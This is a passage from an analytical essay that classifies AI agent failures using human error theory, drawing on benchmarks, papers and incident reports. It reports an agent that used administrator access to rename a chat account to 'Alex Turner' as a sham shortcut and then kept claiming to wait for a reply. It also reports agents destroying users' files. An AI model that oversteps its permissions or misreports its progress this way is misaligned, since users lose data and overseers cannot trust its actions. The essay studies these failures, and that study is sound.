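*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) records separately whether an agent's thought, its action or the action's input was wrong. Its 485 questions each require a chain of calls to tools such as web search, a calculator and stock price lookup. At each step, the model FireFunction-V1 wrote a thought, chose a tool (the action) and supplied its arguments (the action input). Human annotators marked each part as correct or incorrect and rewrote the faulty parts before the run continued. Five combinations of errors occurred. The paper does not use the human error terms, but the combinations correspond to them roughly as follows.

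| Thought | Action | Action input | Nearest human class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | Slip |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Slip |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mistake |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Faulty reasoning, sound action |

The match is loose because a correct thought may be an incomplete plan. An agent may rightly think that it needs Chile's population in 2010 and then search for "Chile population". If it judged that search good enough, the error is a small mistake rather than a slip. The annotators judged whether each part was a reasonable step towards the answer, not whether the input matched what the agent had in mind.

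The researchers then showed 16 models the original and corrected versions of these steps and asked which was better. The best, o1-preview, scored about 80 per cent, and the average was 67.5 per cent. The models often failed when the two versions differed only in the action input, so a wrong argument seems hard to spot even beside the right one. The published breakdown by combination counts the judging models' errors, not the original agent's, so it does not give the proportion of slips. The judging models struggled most with steps between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through a run. Nath and colleagues suggest that an agent has to combine earlier results into the next input at this stage, which is also when it has most opportunity to miscopy a value.

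According to the paper, some Llama models called tools in the wrong format and would have scored higher with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding would not have helped when the call was correctly formatted but the search itself was poor.

*StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 trajectories from newer coding agents for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on assumptions that do not match the agent's environment. At least one such call occurred in 43.9 per cent of trajectories (46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of successful ones). Among runs with such calls, failed runs averaged 5.3 and successful runs 3.1, though failed runs may have been longer. These figures do not show how many of the calls were slips. Many were probably mistakes, because an agent that opens a file it wrongly assumes to exist is doing what it intended.

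*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, sorts failed calls by cause. Missing files, paths or other resources caused 59.5 per cent of failures among the file tools but only 27.3 per cent among shell commands, where faulty commands and scripts caused 53.3 per cent. A missing-path failure can come from a miscopied name, which is a slip, or from a false belief about the folder. It may also not be an error, since trying a path is an easy way to find out whether it exists.

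A high rate of failed calls doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of failed tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) analysed Claude Sonnet 4.6 working on a business-software system, mostly by calling its API directly. About the same proportion of calls failed in successful and unsuccessful tasks.

### Misplaced clicks

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tested whether models that interpret a picture correctly also act on it correctly. Each picture is a grid of nearly identical symbols with a few odd ones. In some tasks the model counts the odd symbols. In others it clicks on the odd symbols inside or outside a given region by writing their row and column numbers in a fixed format. An answer passes only if it contains exactly the right cells. The researchers separately measured how often answers followed the format, and they switched off explicit reasoning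 where they could.

| Model | Valid answers, all tasks (%) | Passed, all tasks (%) | Common failure when clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3 | 23.7 | Invalid action |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.7 | 24.3 | Invalid action |
| GLM-4.6V | 98.8 | 20.7 | Wrong region |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 99.5 | 33.8 | Wrong region |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 99.9 | 50.3 | Wrong region |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 92.2 | Wrong number of cells |

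Invalid actions made up 57 and 55 per cent of the failed clicking answers from the two Claude models. This category includes malformed text, impossible coordinates and, in one task, a stated total that did not match the clicks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-4.6V passed at similar rates, but constrained decoding could substantially help only the Claude model, and some of its repaired answers would no doubt still have selected the wrong cells.

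A click in the wrong region is a slip only if the model had identified the right cells. The researchers therefore kept the picture and the region the same and changed only the required answer, from a count to a set of clicks. GPT-5.5 clicked correctly in 95.8 per cent of the regions it had counted correctly, compared with 52.7 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. A model could count correctly without knowing where the odd symbols were, so some of Qwen's wrong clicks may have been errors of perception.

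Regions with no odd symbols largely avoid this problem, because there is nothing to locate and the correct action is to click nothing. Qwen did this in only 18.3 per cent of the cases where it had correctly counted zero. The failures resemble Norman's capture errors, as if a request for clicks triggered clicking whatever the picture contained. However, the count and the clicks came from separate queries, and the model may have represented the picture differently each time. The result shows that its answers were inconsistent, but not that it still represented the count as zero when it clicked.

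A trained human annotator passed 98.8 per cent of the tasks by selecting cells directly on a web page. The page does not allow malformed clicks, so the comparison with people is fairer for choosing the wrong cell than for invalid actions.

### Failed edits and interface design

Norman argued that design causes many slips. If two switches look the same and sit side by side, people will sometimes press the wrong one, and redesigning the panel will help more than warning them to be careful. Agents are good for testing this idea because researchers can change the interface without changing the model.

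File editing has received the most attention. An agent can rewrite the whole file, use search and replace, or write a unified diff. In search and replace, it quotes the passage to change and supplies the new text. A unified diff marks the lines to remove and add, shows some unchanged lines around them and usually gives line numbers. Search and replace takes much less writing than rewriting the file, but in its strict form the edit fails if the quotation is missing a single space.

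A failed edit can look like a miscopied value even when the agent copied correctly. Sweep, which makes a coding assistant, found that 10 per cent of its agent's edits failed. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* attributes this partly to JetBrains code editors, which remove spaces from the ends of lines when they save a file. Claude models often write such spaces, so the saved file no longer matched the text that the model had written and later quoted. A user who renames something between two of the agent's steps causes the same problem.

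*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested edit formats without relying on the model's judgement, by using a program to convert 97 correct edits into each format and try to apply them. Search and replace failed 11 times, always because the quoted passage appeared more than once in the document. Diffs avoided this by giving line numbers, but used 17 to 64 per cent more tokens. Someone who saw these failures in an agent's log might attribute them to carelessness, even though every edit was correct.

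Other edit formats also cause problems. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports a significant drop in accuracy with a diff-like format and attributes it to the unchanged lines, which seem to confuse the model. It also warns that search and replace can break if the code contains the symbols that separate the old text from the new. In *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a diff format with wordier line markers did poorly in most settings. Scores for applying a search-and-replace edit ranged from 0 to 0.97 depending on the model.

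The effect of a better edit format on the final result is less clear. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents a tool that edits code by its structure, for instance by changing one parameter of a function. When GPT-5-mini had only text replacement instead, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, but its costs rose by 38.7 per cent because it needed more attempts and repairs. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that rewriting the whole file and using search and replace worked about equally well. The research centre imec compared three complete harnesses with two models, and every combination solved between 44 and 53 per cent of the coding tasks. Capable agents apparently recover from many failed edits, so a clumsy interface often adds more to the time and money they spend than to the number of tasks they fail.

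Poorly suited tools can also make an agent fail its task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) gives two pairs of runs by phone-operating agents, with the same harness, model and random seed but different tools. In the first pair, the agent with only a command shell had trouble with nested quotation marks, failed to read the structure of a database and stored the wrong kind of empty value. With a dedicated database tool, it looked at the existing entries and stored the right one. In the second pair both runs succeeded, but the agent with only a shell took ten steps to recover from a single apostrophe in a note, while a file-writing tool did the same work in one call. These are selected examples, though both recurred with a second harness.

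Some harness developers have responded by making edit tools accept inexact quotations. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways of matching a quotation, starting with an exact match and then ignoring differences in spacing, indentation and special characters. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that Gemini CLI uses a language model to repair an edit when its other matching methods fail. Mistral Vibe instead gave up approximate matching and now returns an error unless the quotation matches exactly one passage.

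An edit tool that accepts inexact matches can succeed despite a small copying error, but it can also change a passage the agent did not mean to edit. One of the nine methods looks for passages with the right first and last lines. If it finds several, it requires a similarity of only 0.3 for the text between those lines. A tool that required an exact match would have returned an error message instead.

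These results support Norman's claim that design affects how often actions go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it does so for the same reasons in agents as in people. A person presses the wrong switch because a familiar movement fits both switches. Many of the agents' failures came from having to reproduce text character by character or nest quotation marks correctly. In the cases from Sweep and *Copy-as-Decode*, the action was correct, but the surrounding software made it fail.

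One case is closer to Norman's mode errors, in which an action suits a different state of the machine from the current one. A user of the code editor Cursor reported, in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, that an agent's renaming script overwrote hundreds of files. The script relied on a feature of one command shell, bash, but ran in another, zsh.

### Dropped instructions, skipped steps and lost places

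Calling an omission a lapse requires evidence that the agent had planned the omitted step. In the *Incident Report*, the Gemini user complains that the agent neglected a rule to commit its work, or save a version of it, after every step. This is a lapse only if the agent had adopted the rule, for example by including it in a written plan. The user suspects that many competing instructions led the agent to put finishing the job first. If so, the agent chose to skip the commits, which makes the failure a mistake rather than a lapse.

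Agents also lose their place in a task. Another programmer in the Hacker News thread gave Claude a to-do list, and it started on an item that was already ticked off, deleting the finished database files and writing new ones. People also repeat steps in this way after an interruption. Nath and colleagues' classification of failed runs includes a related error, in which the agent calls a tool again with the same arguments after the call has already worked. Another of their categories covers final answers that address only part of the question. Both resemble lapses, but the categories describe what the agent did and don't identify the cause.

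Whether an agent can be said to forget an instruction depends first on whether the instruction is still in its prompt. If the harness has removed it, "forgetting" describes the effect reasonably well, though the loss happened in the harness. If the instruction is still there, the model can draw on it for every token it writes, but the instruction has too little influence on what the model does next.

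People often forget to do something without losing the intention to do it. Someone who goes out without a letter they meant to post remembers it as soon as they are reminded. An agent that breaks a rule and then recites it when asked has failed in a similar way, except that the agent had the instruction in its input, while the person had to remember unaided. The agent is more like someone who skips a line while reading a checklist.

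The Gemini user noticed that errors increased as the session grew longer, which might suggest a fading memory. ROSE shows that instructions can lose their effect without a long session. Each query was a single short prompt with one picture and a specified region, yet the GLM models still mostly failed by clicking outside that region. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these failures because the models had so little to remember. They may have misjudged where the region was, or processed the instruction without applying it to their clicks.

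The remedy depends on whether the instruction is still in the prompt. If it has dropped out, it has to go back in. If it is present but ineffective, repeating it close to the relevant step might help, but it is safer for the harness to carry out the step itself. For example, if the harness commits the work after every edit, the commits do not depend on the model following an instruction.

Information in the prompt can also go out of date. If an editor strips the spaces from a file after the agent reads it, the prompt still contains an exact copy of the earlier version. Acting on that copy is closer to a mistake than to a lapse, because the agent does what it intends but on the basis of a false belief.

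### The Gemini file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files because of a false belief of this sort. He was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer and had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to Gupta's report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That report has since been deleted, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

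WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts Gupta's technical analysis. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked and moved the files one after another. If the destination of a move does not exist, Windows treats the last part of the path as a new name for the file. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

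By the definitions used here, this failure is a mistake, although it looks like a slip from the outside. The agent meant to move files into a folder and instead destroyed nearly all of them. It issued the command to create the folder as planned, and each move command named the file and destination it intended. But it wrongly believed that the folder now existed, and its later actions followed from that belief.

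It could also have involved a lapse if the agent had planned to check for the folder and then left the check out, but WinBuzzer mentions no such plan. Gupta criticized the agent for never making this read-after-write check, in which a program looks at the result of a change before relying on it.

Why the agent held the belief is harder to settle. If the harness passed on an error message, the agent missed or misread it, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a failure of observation or understanding. If the harness passed on nothing, or something that looked like success, the interface was partly to blame. The agent's last message, quoted in the thread on frontpage, supports the second explanation. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves that followed as successful. But it wrote this after the files had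 gone, and models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable. The second explanation is still a real possibility, since a programmer in the same thread had seen coding tools that did not tell the model whether a terminal command had failed.

The control panel at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way. Listing the contents of the new folder before the first move would have saved Gupta's files, but issuing the move commands more carefully would not have.

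## Wrong diagnoses and bad strategies as rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes

The mistake that lost Gupta's files could have been rule-based or knowledge-based. The agent may have assumed the new folder existed because commands that create folders nearly always work. That would be rule-based, since an assumption that normally holds failed in an unusual case. Or the agent may have considered an unclear output and wrongly concluded that the folder existed, which would be knowledge-based. A developer can address the first kind of mistake by adding an exception to the rule, such as "check that the folder exists before moving anything into it". The second kind calls for clearer output or something that tests the agent's conclusions.

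### Faulty rules and faulty reasoning

Reason traces rule-based mistakes mainly to misapplying good rules, as in the flu diagnosis, and to using bad ones, as in the Clapham wiring. People misapply a good rule when they miss a contra-indication, a sign that the usual response is wrong this time. According to the University of New Mexico course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, which outlines Reason's 1990 list of errors, this is more likely when someone meets the first exception to a rule that has always worked, or has too much information to pick out the sign that matters.

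A rule can be bad because its condition describes the situation wrongly, so that the rule comes to mind at the wrong times, or because its action is wrong, clumsy or inadvisable. Clumsy rules are easy to overlook because they still reach the goal, but with more effort than necessary. Rasmussen's version, which Johnson summarises in *Rasmussen*, also includes recalling a correct rule incorrectly.

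In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason calls people's preference for a familiar rule over fresh reasoning "reluctant rationality", and adds that they are not always aware of it. Someone may sincerely report having thought a problem through when they only matched it to an old one.

Knowledge-based mistakes have other sources. The person's model of the situation may lack something essential, as the junior doctor's did. People also work with whatever is conspicuous and give little weight to what they can't see. They tend to trust their first hypothesis too much and look for evidence that supports it. The householder in the dark kitchen, for example, might decide that a fuse has blown and replace it twice before noticing that the whole street is dark.

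Reason says that biases of this kind shape both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes, so a bias does not show that a mistake is knowledge-based. The New Mexico outline lists confirmation bias and overconfidence under knowledge-based mistakes, but the doctor who settled on flu made a rule-based mistake and was also too confident in a first idea.

### What an agent could use as a rule

An agent's closest equivalent to a rule learned from experience is a habit from training. A model trained on thousands of repairs to date calculations may learn to apply a time-zone fix whenever a date is one day off. Nobody can read such a rule in the model, and a user can't remove it to test whether the agent would behave differently.

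A written instruction is much easier to study, because an observer can read and delete it. But the agent may not follow it. The poker model that copied out a rule and then broke it made a third kind of rule-based mistake on Reason's list, failing to apply a good rule.

The third candidate is a skill file, a reusable set of instructions that the harness can load into the prompt for a particular kind of job. It usually has a short description of when to use it, followed by a procedure, and may include examples, templates and checks. The description works like the condition of a rule and the procedure like its action. The agent compares the description with its task to decide whether to load the rest, much as a person recognises a familiar situation. Unlike a practised person, the agent must read the procedure each time it uses it.

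### Failures caused by skill files

Researchers can test whether a skill file caused a failure by swapping or removing it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) took tasks with automatic tests from two benchmarks and added similar skills from two public websites. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The researchers compared pairs of runs on the same task that differed only in the skill, and blamed the skill for a failure if the other run, with no skill or a different one, passed. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures.

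| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The skill did not suit the task | 2 | A skill for building applications led the agent to omit example files from a software library |
| The skill led to an unsuitable software environment | 13 | The agent tested its work with a newly installed version of a library, but the task's tests used the old one |
| The skill led the agent to do part of the task wrongly, leave it out or run out of time | 86 | The agent gave net exports as a fraction of GDP when the task asked for a percentage |
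| The agent put its output in the wrong place | 24 | The agent followed the usual folder layout instead of the path in the task |

Dong and colleagues' count may understate how often agents misapply good rules. They attributed only 2 of the 125 failures to using a skill outside its scope, but they were judging whether the whole file suited the task. A file can contain dozens of rules, and one of them may not fit a task that suits all the others. Some of the other 123 failures may therefore have come from misapplying good rules rather than from bad rules.

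The 24 misplaced outputs resemble the flu diagnosis more than the bad wiring habit at Clapham. The usual folder layout is a good rule in most projects, but the path in the task was a clear sign that it didn't apply. Much of the largest group may be similar. Dong and colleagues explain that agents often treated a skill's defaults, examples and templates as requirements of the task, which stretches a reasonable rule too far.

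Other cases could be classified as either a bad rule or a good rule misapplied. One task required an agent to make several settings of a program adjustable, including the choice of language model. The skill's example covered the search settings but not the model, and the agent left the model out. The rule was bad if the example was supposed to be complete, but the agent misapplied it if the example was only an illustration. The clearest bad rules are probably in five of the environment failures, where the skill itself specified a software component that didn't work, though those components might have worked on another computer.

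The low count of 2 also depends on how the researchers chose the skills. They kept only public skills whose names and descriptions closely matched those of the benchmark's own skills, and the agent was free to ignore a skill it judged irrelevant. On a website full of badly labelled skills, an agent might use skills outside their scope much more often. In 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run used another skill, so the first skill may simply have failed to help with a task the agent couldn't do unaided.

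Agents also followed clumsy rules. In another 182 cases, the agent completed the task but used more text and more time than in the comparison run, with at least one of them more than doubling. The most common reason, in 67 cases, was excessive testing and checking after the main work was done. A rule such as "run the full test suite and fix every failure" is good advice for a large change but wasteful for a small one.

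The net exports error shows why the paired runs are useful. In a single log, the missing multiplication by 100 looks like a lapse. But the comparison run did multiply by 100, which suggests that the skill caused the error. This isn't proof, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. Repeating each pair of runs would make the evidence stronger.

### Wrong diagnoses in blood cancer cases

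*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to a full molecular description of the disease. In every round, the model could request test results and other information one item at a time. It then had to commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 per cent overall.

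Seventeen of the models produced full reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.6, this time acting as a judge, checked these traces for reasoning errors in 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's work on one round of a case. It found errors in 89 evaluations (8.8 per cent). The three most common were search satisficing, in which the model stops looking once it has one plausible explanation; premature closure, in which it accepts a diagnosis before checking it properly; and anchoring, in which it keeps to a first impression despite evidence against it.

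All three suggest too much trust in a first hypothesis, which sounds like a knowledge-based mistake. But a model could also stop early because the first results matched a familiar pattern and prompted the usual diagnosis, which would be a rule-based mistake. The trace might look the same in both cases, so the labels don't show which kind of mistake the model made.

The judge's list of errors also left out incorrect diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete investigations, which other parts of the study measured. The 8.8 per cent is therefore not the rate of wrong diagnoses. The judge rated 91.1 per cent of the traces as high-quality clinical reasoning, but only 48.7 per cent of first-round diagnoses across all 32 models were fully correct. Most of the wrong or imprecise diagnoses probably came with reasoning in which the judge found no error.

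The reasoning in the traces may have been sensible, and the models may have failed because they never asked for information they needed. Alternatively, the judge may have missed errors, or the traces may have left out what drove the diagnosis. The researchers checked a random sample of only 50 of the judge's assessments. Two other Claude models were among the three with the fewest errors, which could be because they reasoned well or because the judge favours traces like its own.

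The models' requests for information are better evidence, because they can be counted without interpreting the models' reasoning. The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, often leaving molecular results unread. Models that obtained more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation fits that view, but better models might both request more information and have more medical knowledge. Giving the same models every result at the start would test this more directly.

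The evidence for anchoring is mixed. In 323 instances, a model's first diagnosis of a case was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these it was still not fully right at the end. However, 156 of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct also fell short by the last round, mainly because that round required the disease's subtype and other details as well as its name, which had been enough at first.

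In one case, the models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome and later correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia. They got only partial credit because they didn't give the full classification. Braitsch and colleagues describe failures of this sort as anchoring on an early level of detail. That is a loose use of the term, because these models had revised their first impression when the evidence changed. A missing subtype could come from not knowing the classification, which is a knowledge-based mistake, or from knowing it and not applying it, which is a rule-based one.

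### The renamed account

One run in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark in which agents do office work at a simulated software company and consult simulated colleagues, tests the whole scheme. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the run from its published record. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed its own account name to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

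For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The renaming is hard to see as a slip, because the agent had to find the right page, open an account and type a new name, and the name was that of the person it was looking for. However, *TheAgentCompany* says that the agent renamed another user, whereas Wang and colleagues say that it renamed itself. If it meant to rename someone else and changed its own account by accident, that part was a slip. It is also unclear whether the message to the wrong colleague was a slip. The agent may have picked the wrong name from a list, or it may have believed that this person was now Alex Turner.

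The agent plausibly made a rule-based mistake by misapplying a good rule from programming. Programmers often rename things so that a search will find them. If a program looks for a file under one name and the file has another, renaming the file is a good repair. The rule fails for a colleague because changing an account's name to Alex Turner doesn't make Alex Turner the person using it.

The episode could equally be a knowledge-based mistake, since either explanation fits the same clicks on the same page. Perhaps the agent had no rule for what to do when it couldn't find a colleague, so it invented a solution based on a poor understanding of what a name in a chat system does.

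It might also have been a violation. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes violations as usually deliberate departures from rules, without any wish to cause harm. Reason calls breaking a good rule through bad judgement a "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention. The main example is Chernobyl, where the operators shut down one safety system after another, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. If no rule covers the situation, similar bad judgement is a "mistaken improvisation" instead.

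Which of these labels fits depends on whether the agent was breaking a rule. Wang and colleagues treat changes to the user directory as outside its authority. But the agent had administrator access, and neither description of the run includes an instruction to leave accounts alone. A human employee would know without being told that renaming accounts to get a question answered is not allowed. The record doesn't show whether the agent had any equivalent knowledge.

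*TheAgentCompany* lists the incident under "Deceiving oneself" and describes it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task. This suggests that at some level the agent had the information that the solution was a sham, which would make the incident closer to a violation. The long wait is evidence against this, because someone who knew that the real Alex Turner had never received the question would have little reason to wait for an answer. But an agent that has run out of ideas might keep reporting that it is waiting, whatever it believes.

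The wait can be classified separately, as the misapplication of a good rule. Waiting for a reply after asking a question is a good rule, but the agent kept applying it even though, according to Wang and colleagues, two observations contained evidence of what had gone wrong. The agent kept checking only for a reply. In Reason's model, a person should also check whether the plan can still succeed.

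So a single label for the episode would hide several different errors. Even when classifying each step separately, an analyst can't tell whether it was a misapplied rule, bad reasoning or a violation without knowing what the agent had learned and what it took to be forbidden. Part of the overlap comes from the scheme itself, because Reason allows one act to be both a mistake and a violation.

### Recall or reasoning

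The two kinds of mistake are also hard to tell apart in people, but an investigator has more evidence. A person's training is usually on record, and colleagues can say whether the person had met the problem before. An instant answer suggests that the person applied a stored rule, while a long struggle suggests that they had to reason the problem out.

These clues are much weaker for a language model. Its training data are so large that people can rarely tell what is new to it. It can write three pages of argument for an answer it would have given immediately. The grid-world agent, for example, often settled on a move well before announcing it. A model can also work something out internally and write down only the result. These problems made the time-zone fix in the date-test job hard to classify.

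Even detailed annotation doesn't always distinguish rule-based from knowledge-based mistakes. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs from other systems, using a protocol with 38 fields. In 40 of the runs, the error began with a wrong decision despite adequate information. Missing information therefore doesn't explain these errors, but the agent could have either applied an unsuitable habit or reasoned poorly.

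Newly written problems help only a little in telling rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones. Braitsch and colleagues used newly written cases so that none could have been in the models' training data. This prevents a model from recalling the diagnosis, but the model can still apply a stored rule about patients of that type.

A more promising method is to change a familiar puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. In one such puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If a tester changes only the boat, so that it holds all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still describes seven has almost certainly reused the old solution. This is a good rule misapplied, since the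 question includes the detail that rules it out.

People can make a similar error. Reason describes a children's game in which the answers to a string of questions are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke". The last question asks for the name of the white of an egg, and nearly everyone says "yolk". The rhymes account for much of this effect, so the game isn't a pure test of stored rules, but people still give the familiar answer even though the question contains the right one.

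An altered puzzle needs a control, because a model may fail it just because the new version is too hard. The tester can put the same problem into an unfamiliar story, such as moving three machines between two warehouses. If a model solves the warehouse version but gives the old answer of seven crossings for the river version, it has the necessary reasoning ability, and the familiar wording caused the mistake. If it fails both, and its wrong answers don't resemble the old solution, a knowledge-based mistake is more likely.

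Correct answers are harder to interpret. A model that answers "one crossing" may have reasoned it out, or the altered riddle may also have been in its training data, since popular test questions spread quickly. To rule out the second explanation, testers would have to keep writing new alterations. Some wrong answers may also have an innocent explanation, if the model treated the changed detail as a typo and answered the question the user seemed to mean.

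The same method would work for agents. A researcher could prepare two copies of the invoicing program that fail the same test with the same message. One fails because of a time-zone conversion, and the other because the calendar library counts the invoice date as day one. An agent that repairs the first copy and applies the same time-zone fix to the second is probably following a rule. If it instead reads the library and invents a correction for public holidays, the mistake more likely lies in its reasoning, unless it learned that correction from another library.

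## How annotated agent failures divide

Several research groups have collected failed agent runs and labelled the errors in them. Most report far more reasoning errors than action errors. However, the groups draw the line between reasoning and action in different places, and the way they choose and label runs makes slips hard to see. Their counts are therefore weak evidence that agents make many mistakes and few slips, even if reasoning errors are treated as mistakes and action errors as slips.

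### Where the taxonomies draw the line

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, marked 841 errors in 148 runs of agents that searched for information or repaired software. In one run, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. This is a good candidate for a slip. Deshpande and colleagues labelled it a tool selection error, which they count as a reasoning error, along with badly formatted output. Their "system execution" class covers problems such as missing access keys, rate limits and timeouts, so a reader looking there for slips will mostly find faults in the surrounding software.

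*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into decision and execution failures, which resemble Reason's mistakes and slips but do not fully match them. Its decision failures include actions that make no sense given the goal, tool calls with invalid parameters, and output that the harness cannot parse. Under Reason's scheme, an unparseable call would be a slip if the agent had already settled on what to do. Its execution failures are timeouts, running out of steps and overflowing the context window.

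The difference has a large effect on the totals. For DeepSeek-V3.2, parsing failures made up 37.8 per cent of the labels and reasoning deficits 31.8 per cent. Counting both as bad decisions would give a total of about 70 per cent, more than half of which is output in the wrong format. Some of these format errors may still come from mistakes, since a model can misunderstand which format the harness expects.

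*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into three classes: reasoning, control flow (stopping too early, stopping too late or going round in circles) and action. The action class includes "action mismatch", in which the agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which is very close to Norman's slip. However, the language model that looks for mismatches also has to consider whether the action advances the task, so it may flag an action that faithfully follows a bad plan. Bi and colleagues built their own collection by inserting faults into successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often mismatches occur naturally.

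MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, also has a type for actions that contradict reasoning. Its 14 failure types are grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) apply it to IT operations in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. AgentErrorTaxonomy, from 2025, has separate classes for memory, reflection, planning, action and the system. Reason likewise separates memory failures, which he calls lapses. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs and put action and planning failures in one class, with separate classes for failures to monitor and failures to evaluate the outcome. Reason also treats monitoring as central, but combining action and planning failures removes the distinction between slips and mistakes.

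The table compares four of these schemes with the one that *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses for the largest set of hand-labelled failures discussed here.

| Scheme | Main classes | Class of a malformed tool call | Class of an action that contradicts the stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Reasoning; planning and coordination; system execution | Reasoning | Reasoning, in the search example |
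| Zhu and colleagues | Decision; execution | Decision | No separate type |
| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning; control flow; action | Action | Action |
| MAST, as Sebin and colleagues apply it | System design; misalignment between agents; verification | System design | Misalignment between agents |
| Qi and colleagues | Planning; reasoning; observation; action; verification | Action | Action |

### Critical errors in 486 failed runs

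Qi and colleagues built TRAJERRBENCH, a collection of 486 failed runs. Of these, 400 come from the benchmark τ²-Bench, where agents dealt with airline or shop customers and took 29.3 steps on average. The other 86 come from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents worked on large software projects and took 119.7 steps on average. The models included GPT-5 on the customer tasks and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the software tasks.

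Three annotators examined each run for the critical error, the earliest step whose correction would have let the agent succeed if the rest had gone well. They judged this from the record, without rerunning the agent, and assigned the error to a phase of the agent's work.

| Phase of the critical error | τ²-Bench (%) | SWE-Bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Planning | 14.8 | 15.6 |
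| Observation | 13.5 | 0 |
| Action | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Verification | 4.8 | 14.3 |

Reasoning is by far the largest class, but it includes both misread evidence and bad judgement. Qi and colleagues define its types in the instructions for their automatic error detector. In a "wrong choice", the agent bases a decision on evidence it has distorted, for example by citing the wrong value. In an "invalid inference", it usually cites the evidence correctly but concludes too much from it. In a "missing assumption check", it typically relies on an earlier result that does not exist.

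Concluding more than the evidence supports is a mistake. Taking a number from the wrong field could be a slip, since a person who does this usually meant to read the right one. The scheme's observation class includes misreading a tool's output. But a misreading that leads to a decision also fits the definition of a wrong choice, so annotators could put the same error under observation or reasoning.

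This matters most on SWE-Bench Pro, where wrong choices alone made up 40.7 per cent of critical errors. By the written definition, all of these errors involve distorted evidence, but Qi and colleagues describe the pattern as agents choosing the wrong way to implement a change, which is a mistake of judgement. Most of these errors are probably mistakes if the annotators used the label in that looser sense, but an unknown number could be slips if they followed the definition.

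The phase assigned to an error does not always distinguish a lapse from a mistake. In one airline run, a customer with a $200 budget wanted to upgrade to business class. The agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for an extra $152, although the policy in its prompt required the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The automatic detector classified this as a planning error. The agent may have lost track of the policy, which would resemble a lapse, or thought that the policy did not apply, which would be a mistake.

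The annotators also recorded what each critical error conflicted with. Conflicts within a single step, such as a conclusion that contradicts the agent's own words, made up only 1.3 per cent on τ²-Bench and 2.5 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. These low figures don't show that slips seldom decide a run. A slip conflicts with the agent's own plan, and the detector's instructions class an agent that "commits to plan A but issues action B" as a conflict with earlier events, along with misread search results and forgotten facts.

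### How far annotators agree

Qi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

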